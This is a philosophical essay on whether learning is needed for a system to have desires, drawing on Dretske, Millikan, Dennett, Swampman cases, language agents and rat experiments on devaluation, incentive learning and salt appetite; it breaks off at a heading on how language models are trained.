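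*The Practical Requirements for Making a Conscious Robot* (Dennett, 1994) describes a project in which it hardly mattered to the engineers whether a behavior was learned or built in. A team at MIT was building a humanoid robot called Cog, whose elbow motors stuck out where they could easily hit things. The team planned to cover the motors with a membrane that would set off an alarm on contact, and hoped that Cog would soon learn to keep its elbows out of the way. If it didn't, they would wire that behavior in. The next model, Cog-II, could also start with a copy of whatever Cog had learned.

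On Dretske's theory, Cog would protect its elbows for a reason, but at first Cog-II would not, even if it made the same movements using the same circuits. A defender could point out that Cog-II's caution comes from bumps to another robot's elbows, and would be pointless if the engineers had given Cog-II armoured elbows. But Cog's caution would also be pointless if the engineers armoured its elbows overnight. Either robot could drop the habit if it could still learn. So on this defence, the robot's present ability to learn matters, rather than the history of the habit.

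Dennett uses the term "origin chauvinism" for the idea that a thing's origin gives it a value that an indistinguishable copy lacks. Against this idea, he argues that a perfect imitation of a wine is just as good as the wine. That's true of its taste, but a perfect counterfeit banknote is still counterfeit. Whether a purpose is one's own might be more like whether a banknote is genuine, so the wine example doesn't settle the matter. Dennett does think learning could be indispensable in practice. Computer animators could in principle have made *Schindler's List* pixel by pixel, but filming actors was far easier. Similarly, a long infancy may be the only practical way to make a robot with a mind.

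In *Explanation in Biopsychology*, Millikan gives evolution a larger role. She treats desires as a biological category, like eyes or limbs, whose function depends on what earlier members of the category did to keep the lineage going. A desire's function, like a blueprint's, is to bring about what it represents. A desire can have this function even if it usually fails. Millikan mentions a rumoured ability of human babies to hibernate when they fall into very cold water. Hardly any baby uses it, but if it has saved enough of them to keep the relevant genes around, saving babies is its function.

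This seems to leave out most human desires, such as the desire to visit Paris, which our distant ancestors didn't have. Millikan answers with the example of a duckling, which inherits a mechanism for memorising what its mother looks like. If its mother is Sabatha, the memory has the function of helping it recognise Sabatha, though perhaps no memory ever had that function before. A photocopier likewise has the function of copying whatever is in the feeder, and so of copying the particular page placed there. Humans inherit general mechanisms for forming concepts and desires, and the function of a particular desire comes from those mechanisms together with the person's experience. On Millikan's view, learning can give a desire its function only because evolution gave a function to the mechanisms that learn, whereas Dretske thought learning could give an animal something that evolution couldn't.

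Millikan can also avoid saying that hearts and plants want things. In her picture, beliefs model the environment and desires model the organism's goals. In practical thinking, the organism adjusts these models until it finds a way from its present situation to the desired one. Nothing in the scarlet gilia appears to work like this, so its colour change can have a purpose without resulting from a desire. This seems a better reason to exclude the plant than its failure to learn. But it means that desires differ from other things with functions in how they work now, while evolution supplies the standard by which they succeed or fail.

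Millikan concludes that reasons, as such, are not causes, because having a certain history can't push or pull anything. On her view, explaining an action by a reason shows a system doing what it is supposed to do, as when we say that the dishes are clean because they have been through the dishwasher. Dretske wanted reasons, as such, to be causes, but if Ludwig's objection about timing succeeds, Dretske's own theory doesn't achieve this either.

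### Whether selection explains an individual's traits

Dretske answered the evolutionary alternative by arguing that selection explains which organisms exist, not why any one of them behaves as it does. The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober had defended this view of selection in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). He compared selection to a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why the room contains only children who read at that level, but not why any one of them can.

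Karen Neander replied in *What Does Natural Selection Explain?* (1988) that this comparison leaves out the effect of repeated selection. An admission rule has no effect on who learns to read, but natural selection changes which organisms reproduce and therefore which new traits are likely to appear.

For example, suppose that a plant needs two mutations before its flowers can change colour, and that the first is useful by itself. The population is 1,000 plants, and the second mutation occurs in one new plant in 10,000. If only one plant in each generation carries the first mutation, the chance that a given generation will produce a plant with both is about 1 in 10,000. If selection has spread the first mutation to all 1,000 plants, the chance is nearly 1 in 10. So selection helps explain how a plant with both mutations arose, as well as why such plants later became common.

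In a 1995 reply, Sober still denied that selection explains why a particular organism has its traits. The disagreement depends partly on what that question means. Without selection for the first mutation, this plant's parents would probably never have existed, and some other seed might have grown in its place. If a plant could not have come from different parents, removing the selection would remove this plant, not leave it with flowers that don't change colour. So selection may explain why there is a colour-changing plant here without explaining why this plant has the trait rather than lacking it.

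Sober seems right about that narrower question, if organisms couldn't have had different parents. His point also gives Dretske a real difference between selection and learning, since a rat that never had the training would be the same rat without the habit. But this is a difference in what would have happened to the individual, and it is hard to see why that should decide whether a purpose belongs to the individual. Millikan doesn't need Neander to be right. She can assign a function to an inherited mechanism because of what its forerunners did, even if their success doesn't explain why this particular animal has the mechanism.

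### Desire as present organisation

Theories in the other group don't mention history. One is dispositionalism, which includes the common theory that to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote Robert Stalnaker's version, which also defines belief as a disposition to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. A single action doesn't reveal which belief and desire a person has. Someone who puts up an umbrella may think it is raining and want to stay dry, or think the sun is out and want shade. To tell which, we have to consider how the person would act across many situations.

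Interpretationism, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini attribute to Davidson and Dennett, holds that a system has beliefs and desires if an observer can make sense of its behaviour as the rational result of having them. Thermometers might meet this condition, so Dennett also requires that attributing beliefs and desires explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would.

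Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents meet these conditions. A language agent is a large language model inside a program that gives it memory and lets it observe, plan and act. Their main examples are the characters in Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each character has a written description and a growing file of memories. The program uses the language model to rate the importance of the memories, draw general conclusions from them, and write a plan for the next day.

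One character's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the character was disposed to bring about a successful party, and that without this goal little would connect those conversations. The goal was a sentence in a file, and its influence on the character's behaviour didn't come from earlier parties having turned out well. If it was a desire, the threshold claim is false.

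They acknowledge that some theories would exclude the character. On the hedonic theory, wanting a party means being disposed to enjoy it when it seems to be happening, which requires feeling. Eric Schwitzgebel's theory of belief includes dispositions to have conscious experiences as well as dispositions to act and think, so a system disposed only to act and think would be a borderline believer.

A marionette could make all the movements of someone planning a party without wanting one. According to the course slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini address such cases with a "Reality Requirement", under which a thing has no mental states if someone else's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain everything it does. This excludes the marionette and fictional characters, whose writers decide what they do. The Smallville character meets the requirement because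 its designers had no beliefs about what it would say to each neighbour.

On this view, a system's mind can be its own because it works things out, even if it never learns. Working things out, like learning, can make behaviour independent of the designer's beliefs. A chess program with only built-in rules can find a move that its programmers never imagined. But this requirement concerns only how the system pursues its goals, not where it got them. An employee whose boss tells her to organise a party may do it well and in her own way without caring whether the party happens.

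### Whether a stored goal is a desire

Butlin made a similar objection in 2024, which the slides summarise. He accepts that the Smallville characters are agents, because they use their memories to get better at choosing actions that serve their goals. They also represent their goals explicitly, which he thinks brings them a step closer to having desires than animals whose goals are only implicit in what rewards them. But Radioman also has a state that combines with his beliefs to make him turn on radios, though he sees nothing good in doing so. Butlin concludes that a desire has to do more than cause action in this way, and proposes two further conditions.

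One requirement is that the agent must use the desire in practical reasoning. Its way of choosing actions must count as successful or unsuccessful according to whether those actions serve its objectives. A language model's original training gives it the function of predicting the next piece of text. It may also have acquired the function of finding means to goals, but that is a question for research on what such models learn.

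The other condition is that desires must form and change in ways that tend to make them fit together. In people, a common reward signal underlies different desires, frustration leads us to revise desires that conflict, and we endorse some on reflection while suppressing others. The Smallville characters fail this condition. Their designers fixed their goals, and reflection changes the characters' memories but not those goals.

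This second condition brings back something like learning, but it is ambiguous. Butlin may require only that an agent have mechanisms for keeping its representations coherent, which Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, also thinks agents characteristically have. That would be a present ability, which a new agent could have on its first day. But if Butlin means that each desire must have come about through these mechanisms, the condition is about history, and a newborn's hunger would seem to fail it.

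The condition is more plausible if it requires a present ability to learn from consequences. Suppose Smallville's characters could drop goals that kept getting in the way of others. A character that still kept its party goal would have a better claim to want the party, even though somebody else had written the goal. A person brought up to love football is in much the same position. One question in the slides is whether Butlin tailored the condition to exclude language agents. Butlin at least has a reason for it that is unrelated to them, since Radioman's urge is odd largely because it is unconnected to anything else he cares about.

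### Swampman and the five-minute agent

In 1987, Davidson imagined a being with a person's organisation but no history. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, produces an exact physical copy of Davidson. This Swampman walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and pours himself a glass of water. On the dispositional theory, he wants water, because he is disposed to do everything a thirsty man would do. Interpretationism in its simplest form implies the same, since thirst explains his movements as well as it would explain anyone's. Davidson disagreed, because Swampman has never met the friends he seems to recognise.

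In *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, Lalor (1998) explains why theories based on function also deny that Swampman has thoughts when he first appears. Suppose Lalor has a heart attack just as lightning produces his exact double, which also clutches its chest. On these theories, Lalor's heart is failing to perform its function. The double's organ has the same clot, but no history has given it a function, so nothing is wrong with it. By the same reasoning, the double's visual system has no function, so it can't misrepresent the world. Dretske makes a similar point with an accidental double of a car.

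Neander goes further and argues that Swampman couldn't acquire desires by learning. On this view, learning depends on basic abilities to perceive and think, and these have no functions unless they evolved. However long he lived, Swampman would only "replica-learn" and acquire replicas of desires. Dretske's theory seems to imply the milder view that Swampman would want water from the start, as the untrained rat may already want food, but that this desire wouldn't yet be his reason for doing anything.

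Butlin also accepts that Swampman would not immediately be an agent, citing Millikan and Shea. But Shea also counts an organism's persistence as a source of functions. On this account, Swampman could begin to acquire functions once drinking had helped keep him alive, even if he learned nothing from it. However, Shea developed the account for simpler mental representations and set beliefs and desires aside, so it may not extend to wanting.

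Lalor thinks Swampman's states could be about things within a moment of his appearing. Suppose a fly buzzes around his head as he appears, and his hand starts to move just as Lalor's would. If there were no fly, he would soon stop. Because there is one, he keeps waving and follows it with his eyes, and by then, Lalor argues, the states that control his hand are about the fly. If he were instead miraculously moved from planet to planet, each with a different insect that looked like a fly, too quickly to complete a single act of perception, his states would be about none of those insects. On this view, content needs some causal history, but a single act can supply it, and Swampman doesn't have to change in any lasting way. Dennett said something similar when Dretske questioned him about duplicates in the discussion of the Cog paper. He said a duplicate would have to be in some environment and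 would be situated there as soon as it acted.

Denying that Swampman wants water creates several problems. We would need another word for the state that makes him cross the kitchen and curse when the tap is dry, and we would use it in nearly all the ways we use "desire". Evolutionary theories might also imply that any children he had would want things though he did not, because the fit between his inner states and the world would have kept him alive to have them, which is a kind of selection. Lalor considers this possibility and remarks that even one generation of zombies is too many.

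Defenders of these theories answer that they are trying to find out what thoughts are, not how we would describe strange cases. Lalor adds that our intuitions about Swampman come from a world in which things that look, walk and quack like ducks are always ducks. This is a fair reply if the only objection is the intuition that Swampman wants water. It is less convincing if the theory is supposed to explain why purposes matter, because few people would ask where Swampman came from before deciding whether to give him water he was begging for.

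Ludwig notes that the intuition about his five-minute-old agent is especially clear if you are the agent, and this raises a different problem. Suppose you are thirsty and get up to look for water. Even if you were convinced that your memories were false and you were five minutes old, it would be very strange to conclude that you had no reason to get up, or that you would have one only after a drink had reinforced your search. Dretske could say that ordinary explanations take a normal past for granted, and that you would have discovered something surprising about yourself. But he began with the thought that he knows why he went to the kitchen without a biologist telling him. If his reasons depend on his past, and he can't tell by introspection whether he has had one, that knowledge is less secure than he wanted. Ludwig doesn't rest his case against Dretske on this example, but the example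 seems stronger than he suggests.

Saying that Swampman and the five-minute agent have desires also creates two problems. The first is that we lose an easy explanation of how inner states can go wrong. This is a smaller problem for desires than for hearts, since a desire for water fails if no water comes, whatever its history. But we still have to explain what makes it a desire for water rather than for something else, such as the feeling of a wet mouth. Millikan can appeal to what helped earlier thirsty animals survive. The dispositionalist has to find the answer in what Swampman would do, for example by asking whether he would accept a drug that gave him the feeling while he died of thirst. The second problem is that an exact copy made deliberately would have the same desires, even if a company had made it to profit from them. People who think such desires are borrowed would need another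 explanation of what is wrong with them.

### Wanting as a matter of degree

Perhaps a system can want things without crossing any threshold. Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, argues that no system, human or otherwise, perfectly tracks what would be appropriate in its circumstances, just as no bearing is entirely without friction. Some systems just come closer than others. There is no sharp line between natural selection stumbling on a solution and an engineer understanding one, since some engineers have brilliant insights and others are dull and use whatever occurs to them. Dennett thinks there is no answer to how flexible and sensitive to reasons a system must be before its purposes are real.

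Learning then matters because it makes a system more flexible. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett proposed that an animal wants food if that desire is what unites the many ways it behaves. Dennett replies that a critic could always call such behaviour a long list of separate reflexes. The two descriptions lead to different predictions, because an animal that wants food should also do suitable things that nobody has yet seen it do. Dennett says Bennett allows that either evolution or learning could justify this expectation, and Dennett agrees. Learning would then be one way for a system to get an organisation that supports such predictions, and evidence that the system has it.

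The view that wanting comes in degrees fits the gradual cases well, since nobody can identify the pellet that turned a rat's fumbling into action for a reason. But it doesn't by itself show that learning is optional. If learning, flexibility, planning and other capacities each add something to how fully a system wants things, a system could have a good deal of desire without any learning. If they combine more like numbers multiplied together, a system that has never learned wants nothing, whatever its other capacities. The case of the five-minute agent suggests that they add up, since someone with no history but otherwise like us seems to want things about as much as we do.

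How flexibly an agent can pursue an aim also differs from how far the aim is its own. An assistant may be extremely resourceful in pursuing an aim that is entirely somebody else's, whereas a baby has few ways to get milk but wants it on its own account. A scale that measures only flexibility will not satisfy anyone who thinks ownership matters.

### A newborn's hunger

Dennett would have little trouble saying that the baby wants milk. The robot Cog was going to have built-in preferences, and he wrote that it could therefore be "bothered" when something thwarted them and "pleased" when something advanced them. He thought we had parallel reasons for saying that things matter to Cog and that they matter to us. If preferences installed by engineers are enough for things to matter to a robot, inherited ones are enough for a baby.

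Millikan's theory implies that a newborn's hunger has the function of getting it fed, even if it has never fed before. It is less certain that this hunger is a desire in her full sense. Such desires model a goal and are used in reasoning about how to reach it, and a newborn may only turn its head, suck and cry. Its hunger might then be a simpler state with an inherited purpose, and become more like an adult's desire as the baby learns what it can do.

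Dispositionalists and interpretationists judge whether the baby wants milk by how it behaves, whether or not its hunger is inherited. If it would try various things to get milk and stop when it had enough, it wants milk. If a short list of reflexes explains its behaviour just as well, saying it wants milk adds little, and its hunger is at best a borderline desire. On the hedonic theory, the baby need only be disposed to enjoy getting milk. So an actual newborn may be less likely to count as having desires on theories that ignore history than on those that let evolution supply the history, which makes experiments on unlearned wants in animals relevant to both.

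The two groups clearly disagree only about a swamp newborn, a baby created by lightning. It would cry as loudly as an ordinary baby and settle when fed, so dispositionalists and interpretationists would say it wants milk just as much. Millikan would have to say that its crying had no purpose yet.

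## Animal experiments on learning and wanting

Experiments on ordinary animals can test whether learning ever occurs without wanting, or wanting without learning, although no laboratory can produce a swamp newborn. If learning from consequences is sufficient for wanting, anything that learns this way should want something, even a piece of an animal. If it is necessary, an animal shouldn't want anything it hasn't learned to want from the consequences of its own behaviour. Testing either claim requires a way to tell what an animal wants without assuming how wanting relates to learning.

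### Two criteria for belief and desire

In 1990, the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a way to test whether an animal's action calls for explanation by belief and desire. They defended it against two critics, Allen and Bekoff, in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995). They argued that an action calls for such an explanation only if experiments show that it depends on both a belief that it will produce a certain outcome and a desire for that outcome. Experimenters can test for the belief by changing what the action produces, and for the desire by making the outcome more or less attractive. The animal should act differently in both cases.

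Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon whose behaviour fails the criterion for belief. It had learned that a small visual signal meant food, and it pecked at the signal whenever it appeared. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the bird pecked. At first it pecked on every trial and got nothing, so the signal no longer predicted food and the pecking died out. Once the bird stopped pecking, food followed the signal again and the pecking came back. The pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

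Allen and Bekoff had suggested that an animal in this position might go on believing that its approach works, because it still gets food some of the time. But the pigeon got food only when it held back, and getting food made it start pecking again. If it had been pecking to get food, it should have learned that pecking didn't work. Pecking at signs of food presumably helps pigeons get food in the wild, where no one takes the food away. Heyes and Dickinson argue that evolution can make behaviour look rational in natural surroundings even if the animal isn't acting on a belief, so experimenters have to test the behaviour in unnatural ones.

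They don't think failing such a test is conclusive, since the experimenter may have changed the wrong thing. Dickinson and a colleague found that making hungry rats thirsty made them work harder for sugar water only if they had previously consumed sugar water and food pellets while thirsty. Someone who didn't know this could easily conclude that the rats' pressing had nothing to do with desire.

### Learning in a severed spinal cord

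The case against sufficiency is clearest in experiments where researchers cut a rat's spinal cord in the upper back, so that the lower cord has no contact with the brain. *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation* describes the usual apparatus. The rat rests in a tube with its hind legs hanging down and an electrode taped to one paw. When that leg straightens, the tip of the electrode touches salt water and completes a circuit. A shock to a leg muscle then makes the leg bend.

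Grau, Barstow and Joynes (1998), in *Instrumental Learning Within the Spinal Cord*, gave one group of these rats a shock whenever the leg straightened. Each rat in a second, "yoked" group got its shocks at the same times as a partner in the first group, whatever its own leg was doing. The first group kept the leg bent for longer and longer, but the yoked rats did not. Since the two groups received the same shocks, the difference must have come from the link between shock and leg position.

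The experimenters then let all the rats control the shock by bending the same leg. The trained rats relearned quickly, while the yoked rats failed to learn at all. *Central nociceptive sensitization vs. spinal cord training* adds a comparison with rats that had received no shocks. These rats learned more slowly than the trained rats, but they did learn, so uncontrollable shock seems to damage the cord's ability to learn, and the damage lasts more than a day.

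In *Two inhibitory neuronal classes govern acquisition and recall of spinal sensorimotor adaptation*, Lavaud, Bichara and colleagues (2024) used mice in a similar set-up to begin identifying the cells responsible. According to RIKEN's *Brainless memory makes the spinal cord smarter than previously thought*, mice that got shocks when a leg drooped were holding it up within ten minutes, while their yoked partners were not. When the experimenters swapped the roles the next day, the mice that had learned still held their legs up, although their own leg position no longer controlled the shocks.

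The team also tested six kinds of genetically altered mice, each with a different set of spinal neurons disabled. Disabling certain neurons on the back side of the cord prevented learning. Silencing a different set on the belly side the day after training made the cords respond as if they had learned nothing. When the team excited this second set, the mice moved their legs back to the safe position 80% faster.

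This is literally learning from consequences. If such learning were sufficient for wanting, we would have to attribute a desire to avoid shock to the lower half of a spinal cord. The desire could hardly belong to the rat as we ordinarily think of it, because no signal of the shock reaches its brain.

These experiments don't show that the cord meets the criterion for desire. They don't make the shock harmless after training to see whether the leg relaxes before the cord can relearn. They also don't show that the cord would produce a different movement if bending the leg stopped working. In *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function* (2024), Grau, Hudson and colleagues suggest a fairly simple explanation of what the cord does. The shock always begins with the leg in the same position, so signals from the leg at that moment already carry information about how position and shock are related.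 They compare this with tapping a finger on a table, where the contact always comes during the downward movement. The cord therefore need not store separate records of the movement and its result and then work out how they are related.

Spinal learning only strengthens a response that the shock already produced. Grau and colleagues argue that this is no reason to dismiss it, because standard examples of learning in whole animals also build on existing behavior. Even a rat that learns to press a bar for food is building on things it already tends to do. This seems right, so anyone who thinks learning is sufficient for genuine reasons and desires in the rat needs a different reason to exclude the spinal cord.

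Dretske has a good reason to exclude some cases of spinal learning. Grau and colleagues found that after 30 minutes of training, the leg stayed up even when they numbed the cord, cut the nerve to the leg, or removed the part of the cord that had done the learning. It dropped when they gave a drug that blocks the chemical signal from nerve to muscle. The change that kept the leg up was therefore largely at the junction between nerve and muscle. Dretske's theory needs an internal state that causes a movement because of what it indicates, and no state of the cord can be doing this once the cord is gone.

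The mice are a harder case for him, because what they remembered a day later depended on neurons in the spinal cord. He could accept that the cord has a proto-belief about the leg, as Lockery and Stich think he must accept for sea slugs. Or he could say that only whole animals have reasons. That is plausible, but he would then have to explain what makes something a whole animal in the relevant sense, and he couldn't do that by appealing to learning.

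Other theorists can exclude the spinal cord more easily. In the 1998 experiments, delaying the start and end of each shock by a tenth of a second prevented the learning. Butlin requires a way of learning that can credit an action for what happens later in an episode, and a system that fails to learn with so short a delay probably lacks it. Ginsburg and Jablonka require unlimited associative learning, which includes learning across gaps in time and many other abilities that nobody would expect a spinal cord to have.

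Arpaly and Schroeder would ask whether the spinal cord has a reward signal. They define a reward signal by its role in learning, not by its location, so a cord cut off from the dopamine system could still have one. There is a little evidence of such a signal, which might be a problem for their theory. When Grau and colleagues paired two cues with shock in rats with severed cords, the presence of a stronger cue reduced learning about a weaker one. Learning from prediction errors has this effect, because once the strong cue predicts the shock, little error remains to drive learning about the weak one. However, other mechanisms could produce the same result. The theory also requires that the system represent what it desires, and an increase in flexion isn't much evidence that the cord does.

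### Pressing for food that has lost its appeal

A whole rat pressing a lever looks much more like an animal that wants something, but its pressing might still come only from a stimulus-response link of the kind Thorndike described. Adams and Dickinson (1981) tested this possibility in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. Hungry rats earned one kind of food by pressing a lever and received another kind free. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in the other they alternated within each session.

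The experimenters then made the rats ill after eating, which gave one group an aversion to the food it had earned and a control group an aversion to the free food. They then let the rats press the lever again, but without producing food. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the controls.

Both groups had acquired an aversion, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so illness alone can't explain the difference. No food arrived during the test, so the rats can't have stopped pressing in response to getting something nasty. They must have stored information about which food went with the lever, and their pressing must have depended on both that information and what they had since learned about the food.

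This is good evidence that the pressing met the criterion for desire, but weaker evidence about belief, because the rats might have connected the lever with a certain food without believing that pressing it produced the food. To test that, an experimenter has to change what pressing does, as in the pigeon experiment.

The result also creates a difficulty for Dretske. He can explain the rats' pressing by the food that followed earlier presses. But no press had been followed by illness-inducing food before the rats cut back, so the consequences of pressing don't explain the reduction. He can reply that a motivational state had changed, and his theory gives such states a role. This seems right, but much of the explanation then lies in how the rat's present states work together.

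Habits provide a better argument against sufficiency. Adams reported in 1982 that after much longer training, rats kept pressing even though they had acquired an aversion to the food. They had learned to press because it produced food, but their pressing no longer depended on whether they wanted any. It is hard to maintain that such pressing expresses a desire for pellets the rat would refuse to eat.

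The reward schedule matters as well as the amount of training. On some schedules, a rat that presses faster gets more food. On others, food becomes available only after an unpredictable wait, and extra presses before then earn nothing. Devaluation usually reduces pressing more after training on the first kind of schedule, plausibly because it gives the rat more opportunity to notice what its pressing achieves.

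Researchers have struggled to produce habits in people by overtraining them, so practice alone may not turn human actions into habits of this kind. Even in rats, the evidence for a habit is that devaluing the food had no detectable effect on pressing, which could also happen if the aversion was too weak or the experiment too small. A convincing experiment needs to show that the rats refuse the food and that the same treatment reduces pressing in rats with less training.

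Habits are compatible with Arpaly and Schroeder's view, which already distinguishes them from desires. They can say that the rat's desire for food once drove the learning that produced the habit. Ginsburg and Jablonka can say that the rat can still revalue what it has learned, even if this press doesn't use that ability.

Dretske has a harder choice, because habitual pressing has the right structuring cause but no longer depends on hunger in the way his account expects. He can deny that the rat now presses because it wants food. But he would then have to require present sensitivity to a desire as well as the right history, so learning would not be sufficient on his view either.

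### Learning what a drink is worth

These results suggest that learning isn't sufficient for wanting, but some experiments suggest that it contributes more to desire than one might expect. In one that Balleine published in 1992, well-fed rats learned to press a lever for an unfamiliar food. When he later made them hungry and disconnected the lever, they pressed more than before only if they had already eaten the food while hungry. Similarly, rats that had learned to press while hungry pressed less when full only if they had already eaten the food while full.

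In *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action*, Dickinson and Balleine (1994) argue that hunger doesn't directly make a rat work harder for a food it already knows how to get. They think the rat first has to learn how good the food is when it is hungry, by eating it in that state, a process they call incentive learning.

Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, found the same pattern with thirst. They started with 32 rats, but four never learned to press, which left four groups of seven. Before training, half the rats tried a flavoured sugar or starch solution with free access to water, and half tried it after 22.5 hours without water. All of them then learned to press for the solution while they weren't thirsty. After training, each rat tasted the solution again in the same state as the first time. Half the rats from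 each condition then had a 20-minute test while thirsty, and half while not thirsty, with no solution available.

Thirsty rats that had tasted the solution while thirsty pressed the lever more than any other group. Thirsty rats that had tasted it only when they weren't thirsty pressed no more than rats that weren't thirsty during the test. When pressing delivered the solution again, both thirsty groups pressed rapidly, so the solution was rewarding to both. The rats that had never tasted it while thirsty seem not to have known how rewarding it would be.

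Lopez and Paredes-Olay trained 16 more rats on two levers, one for each solution, to test whether the earlier tasting had simply made the whole cage more exciting to a thirsty rat. Every rat had tasted one solution while thirsty and the other while not thirsty. When thirsty rats could choose between the levers, they favoured the one that had delivered the solution they had tasted while thirsty. Excitement about the cage would not explain this preference, because it would have affected both levers equally.

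This is the best experimental support for the idea that learning helps to form desires. A need for water doesn't automatically become a desire for everything that would relieve it. But the rats learned the value of the drink by tasting it in separate cages with no levers, not from the consequences of pressing. At most they learned from the consequences of drinking, which isn't the recruitment Dretske had in mind. And they didn't have to learn to find the drink rewarding when they were thirsty, because tasting it revealed that they already did.

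Dretske's pure desires fit this surprisingly well. Thirst made the solution reinforcing straight away, so on his account the rats wanted it before they had tasted it while thirsty, but this desire did not yet affect how much they pressed. The standing desires in Arpaly and Schroeder's theory lead to the same conclusion, which is odd in the same way as saying that Marge wanted frog legs before she tried them. Pober's version, on which the rat wants the drink once signs of it produce a reward signal, better explains when the rat starts to work for it.

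### A sudden appetite for salt

Rats don't always need a taste in the new state before their wanting changes. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with three metal levers that came out of the cage wall. One lever appeared with a sound just before a tube squirted a 9% salt solution into the rat's mouth. The solution was about three times as salty as seawater, and it disgusted the rats. A second lever was followed by sugar solution and a third by nothing. Unlike in the other experiments, what the rats did to the levers didn't affect what they received.

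After at least 50 pairings, the rats reliably turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. The experimenters then injected drugs that mimic the body's signals of sodium deficiency, which the rats had never experienced. The next day, they presented the levers without any solution.

The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went up to it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pushed it down over ten times more than on any earlier day, although the salt had disgusted them every time they had tasted it. They showed no new interest in the lever that predicted nothing, and no extra interest in the sugar lever, so the drugs hadn't just made them more active or fonder of levers. After their sodium levels had recovered, the salt lever lost much of its attraction, although they hadn't tasted the 9% solution since the day of the test.

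Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula. Leaving out events further in the future, it is:

current pull of the cue = r + log κ

Here r is the value the animal has learned from past experience, and κ depends on its present bodily state. If the state is the same as in training, κ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the cue keeps its learned value. If that value is −2 and salt deficiency raises κ to 100, the natural logarithm is about 4.6, and the pull of the cue becomes about 2.6. The pull can become positive because the logarithm is added to r, whereas multiplying −2 by a positive number would keep it negative. But κ must be specific to salt, or the sugar lever should have become more attractive too, and the formula does not explain how the brain picks out the right cue.

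If the rats wanted salt when they first approached the lever, learning from consequences isn't necessary for wanting. Nothing they had done had ever been followed by salt they enjoyed, and approaching the lever had never earned them anything. They had learned that the lever meant salt, so learning gave their appetite an object. But the appetite itself, and its effect on how they treated the lever, must have come mostly from how rats are built.

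However, Robinson and Berridge put "wanting" in quotation marks, and there is some reason for caution. The rats' behaviour changed as soon as the value of salt did, as the criterion for desire requires, but the experiment didn't test for a belief. Gnawing the lever did not produce salt, and the rats had no reason to think it would. In this respect they resemble the pigeon that pecked at a signal for food even when pecking prevented it from getting the food.

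Other evidence isn't open to quite the same objection. Robinson and Berridge mention earlier studies in which salt-deficient rats pressed more on a lever that had come with salt, or went back to a place where they had found it. They object that these rats may have been seeking relief from distress rather than attracted to the cue itself. This hardly matters for the question of necessity, since seeking relief is also wanting something. But they also cite experiments in which salt-deficient rats didn't work for salt until they had tasted it while deficient.

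Dretske could say that the deficient rats had a pure desire for salt, which on his theory needs no earlier learning. But he can't easily explain why they approached the lever. Through training, the inner state that indicated the lever had come to control turning away from it, yet the same state suddenly produced the opposite movement. This is a simple animal version of Ludwig's objection about the plasticity of behaviour.

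Ginsburg and Jablonka have less to explain. They would say that a rat can feel a need it has never had before, and that a learned cue can become a goal as soon as it predicts that the need will be satisfied.

The reward theory gives the most natural account of the salt rats. In a separate set of 21 rats, Robinson and Berridge measured a protein that marks recent activity in neurons. The salt cue and salt deficiency together raised its level more than fourfold in a region containing dopamine cells, compared with rats in a normal state. So the cue engaged the reward system before the rats had tasted salt in the new state. Schroeder's view that such appetites are only instrumental to a desire for bodily balance complicates this account. These rats had had no chance to learn that salt would correct a deficiency, so it would be simpler to say that the deficiency made them want salt for its own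 sake.

The experiment also fits theories that tie desire to pleasure. Carruthers argues in *Pleasure and Desire* that to desire something is to represent it with pleasure built in, though the pleasure need not be conscious. Near the end of each appearance of the salt lever, over 80% of the deficient rats made the tongue and paw movements that rats make when something tastes good. They seemed to anticipate enjoying a taste they had only ever disliked.

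### Why the results differ

A rat that lacks salt knows at once that salt is good, but a thirsty rat has to learn that a drink is good. *Incentive learning vs Dead Sea salt experiment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that this puzzling difference depends on how close the outcome is. In the salt experiment, the lever came out for eight seconds and the salt followed immediately. In the incentive learning experiments, a rat had to press a lever, walk to a food or drink dispenser, and open a flap. The post proposes that bodily needs directly affect responses to what is about to happen, while actions with more distant results depend on previously learned values.

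Balleine's 1992 experiment provides some evidence for this. Rats that had learned to press while hungry kept pressing when they were full, but they seldom opened the flap to reach the food. Rats that had trained while full pressed slowly when they were hungry, but opened the flap often. So a change in hunger affected flap opening without any incentive learning, although the same rats needed incentive learning before the change affected their pressing. The smell of food near the flap might explain this. But according to the post, in an experiment published in 1995, incentive learning had a small effect on actions with almost immediate results and a larger effect on actions with more distant results.

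Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that night. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he saw the fruit on the stalls, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth.

During that walk, Dickinson seems to have wanted watermelon in one sense but not in another. The same goes for a full rat that presses the lever and then ignores the flap. If babies are at all like rats in this respect, a newborn at the breast is like a rat at the flap, because almost nothing separates it from the milk. Hunger could move it to suck without any lesson, but it might need quite a few lessons before hunger could make it reach for a bottle across the room.

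## Whether gradient training counts as the model's own learning

When food follows a rat's lever press, the rat's own brain changes its connections. After a language model writes a good answer in training, however, a separate program calculates and applies changes to the model's weights. Anyone who makes learning the threshold for wanting has to decide whether this counts as the model's own learning. The answer depends partly on the stage of training, because developers train language models in two quite different stages.

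### How developers train a language model

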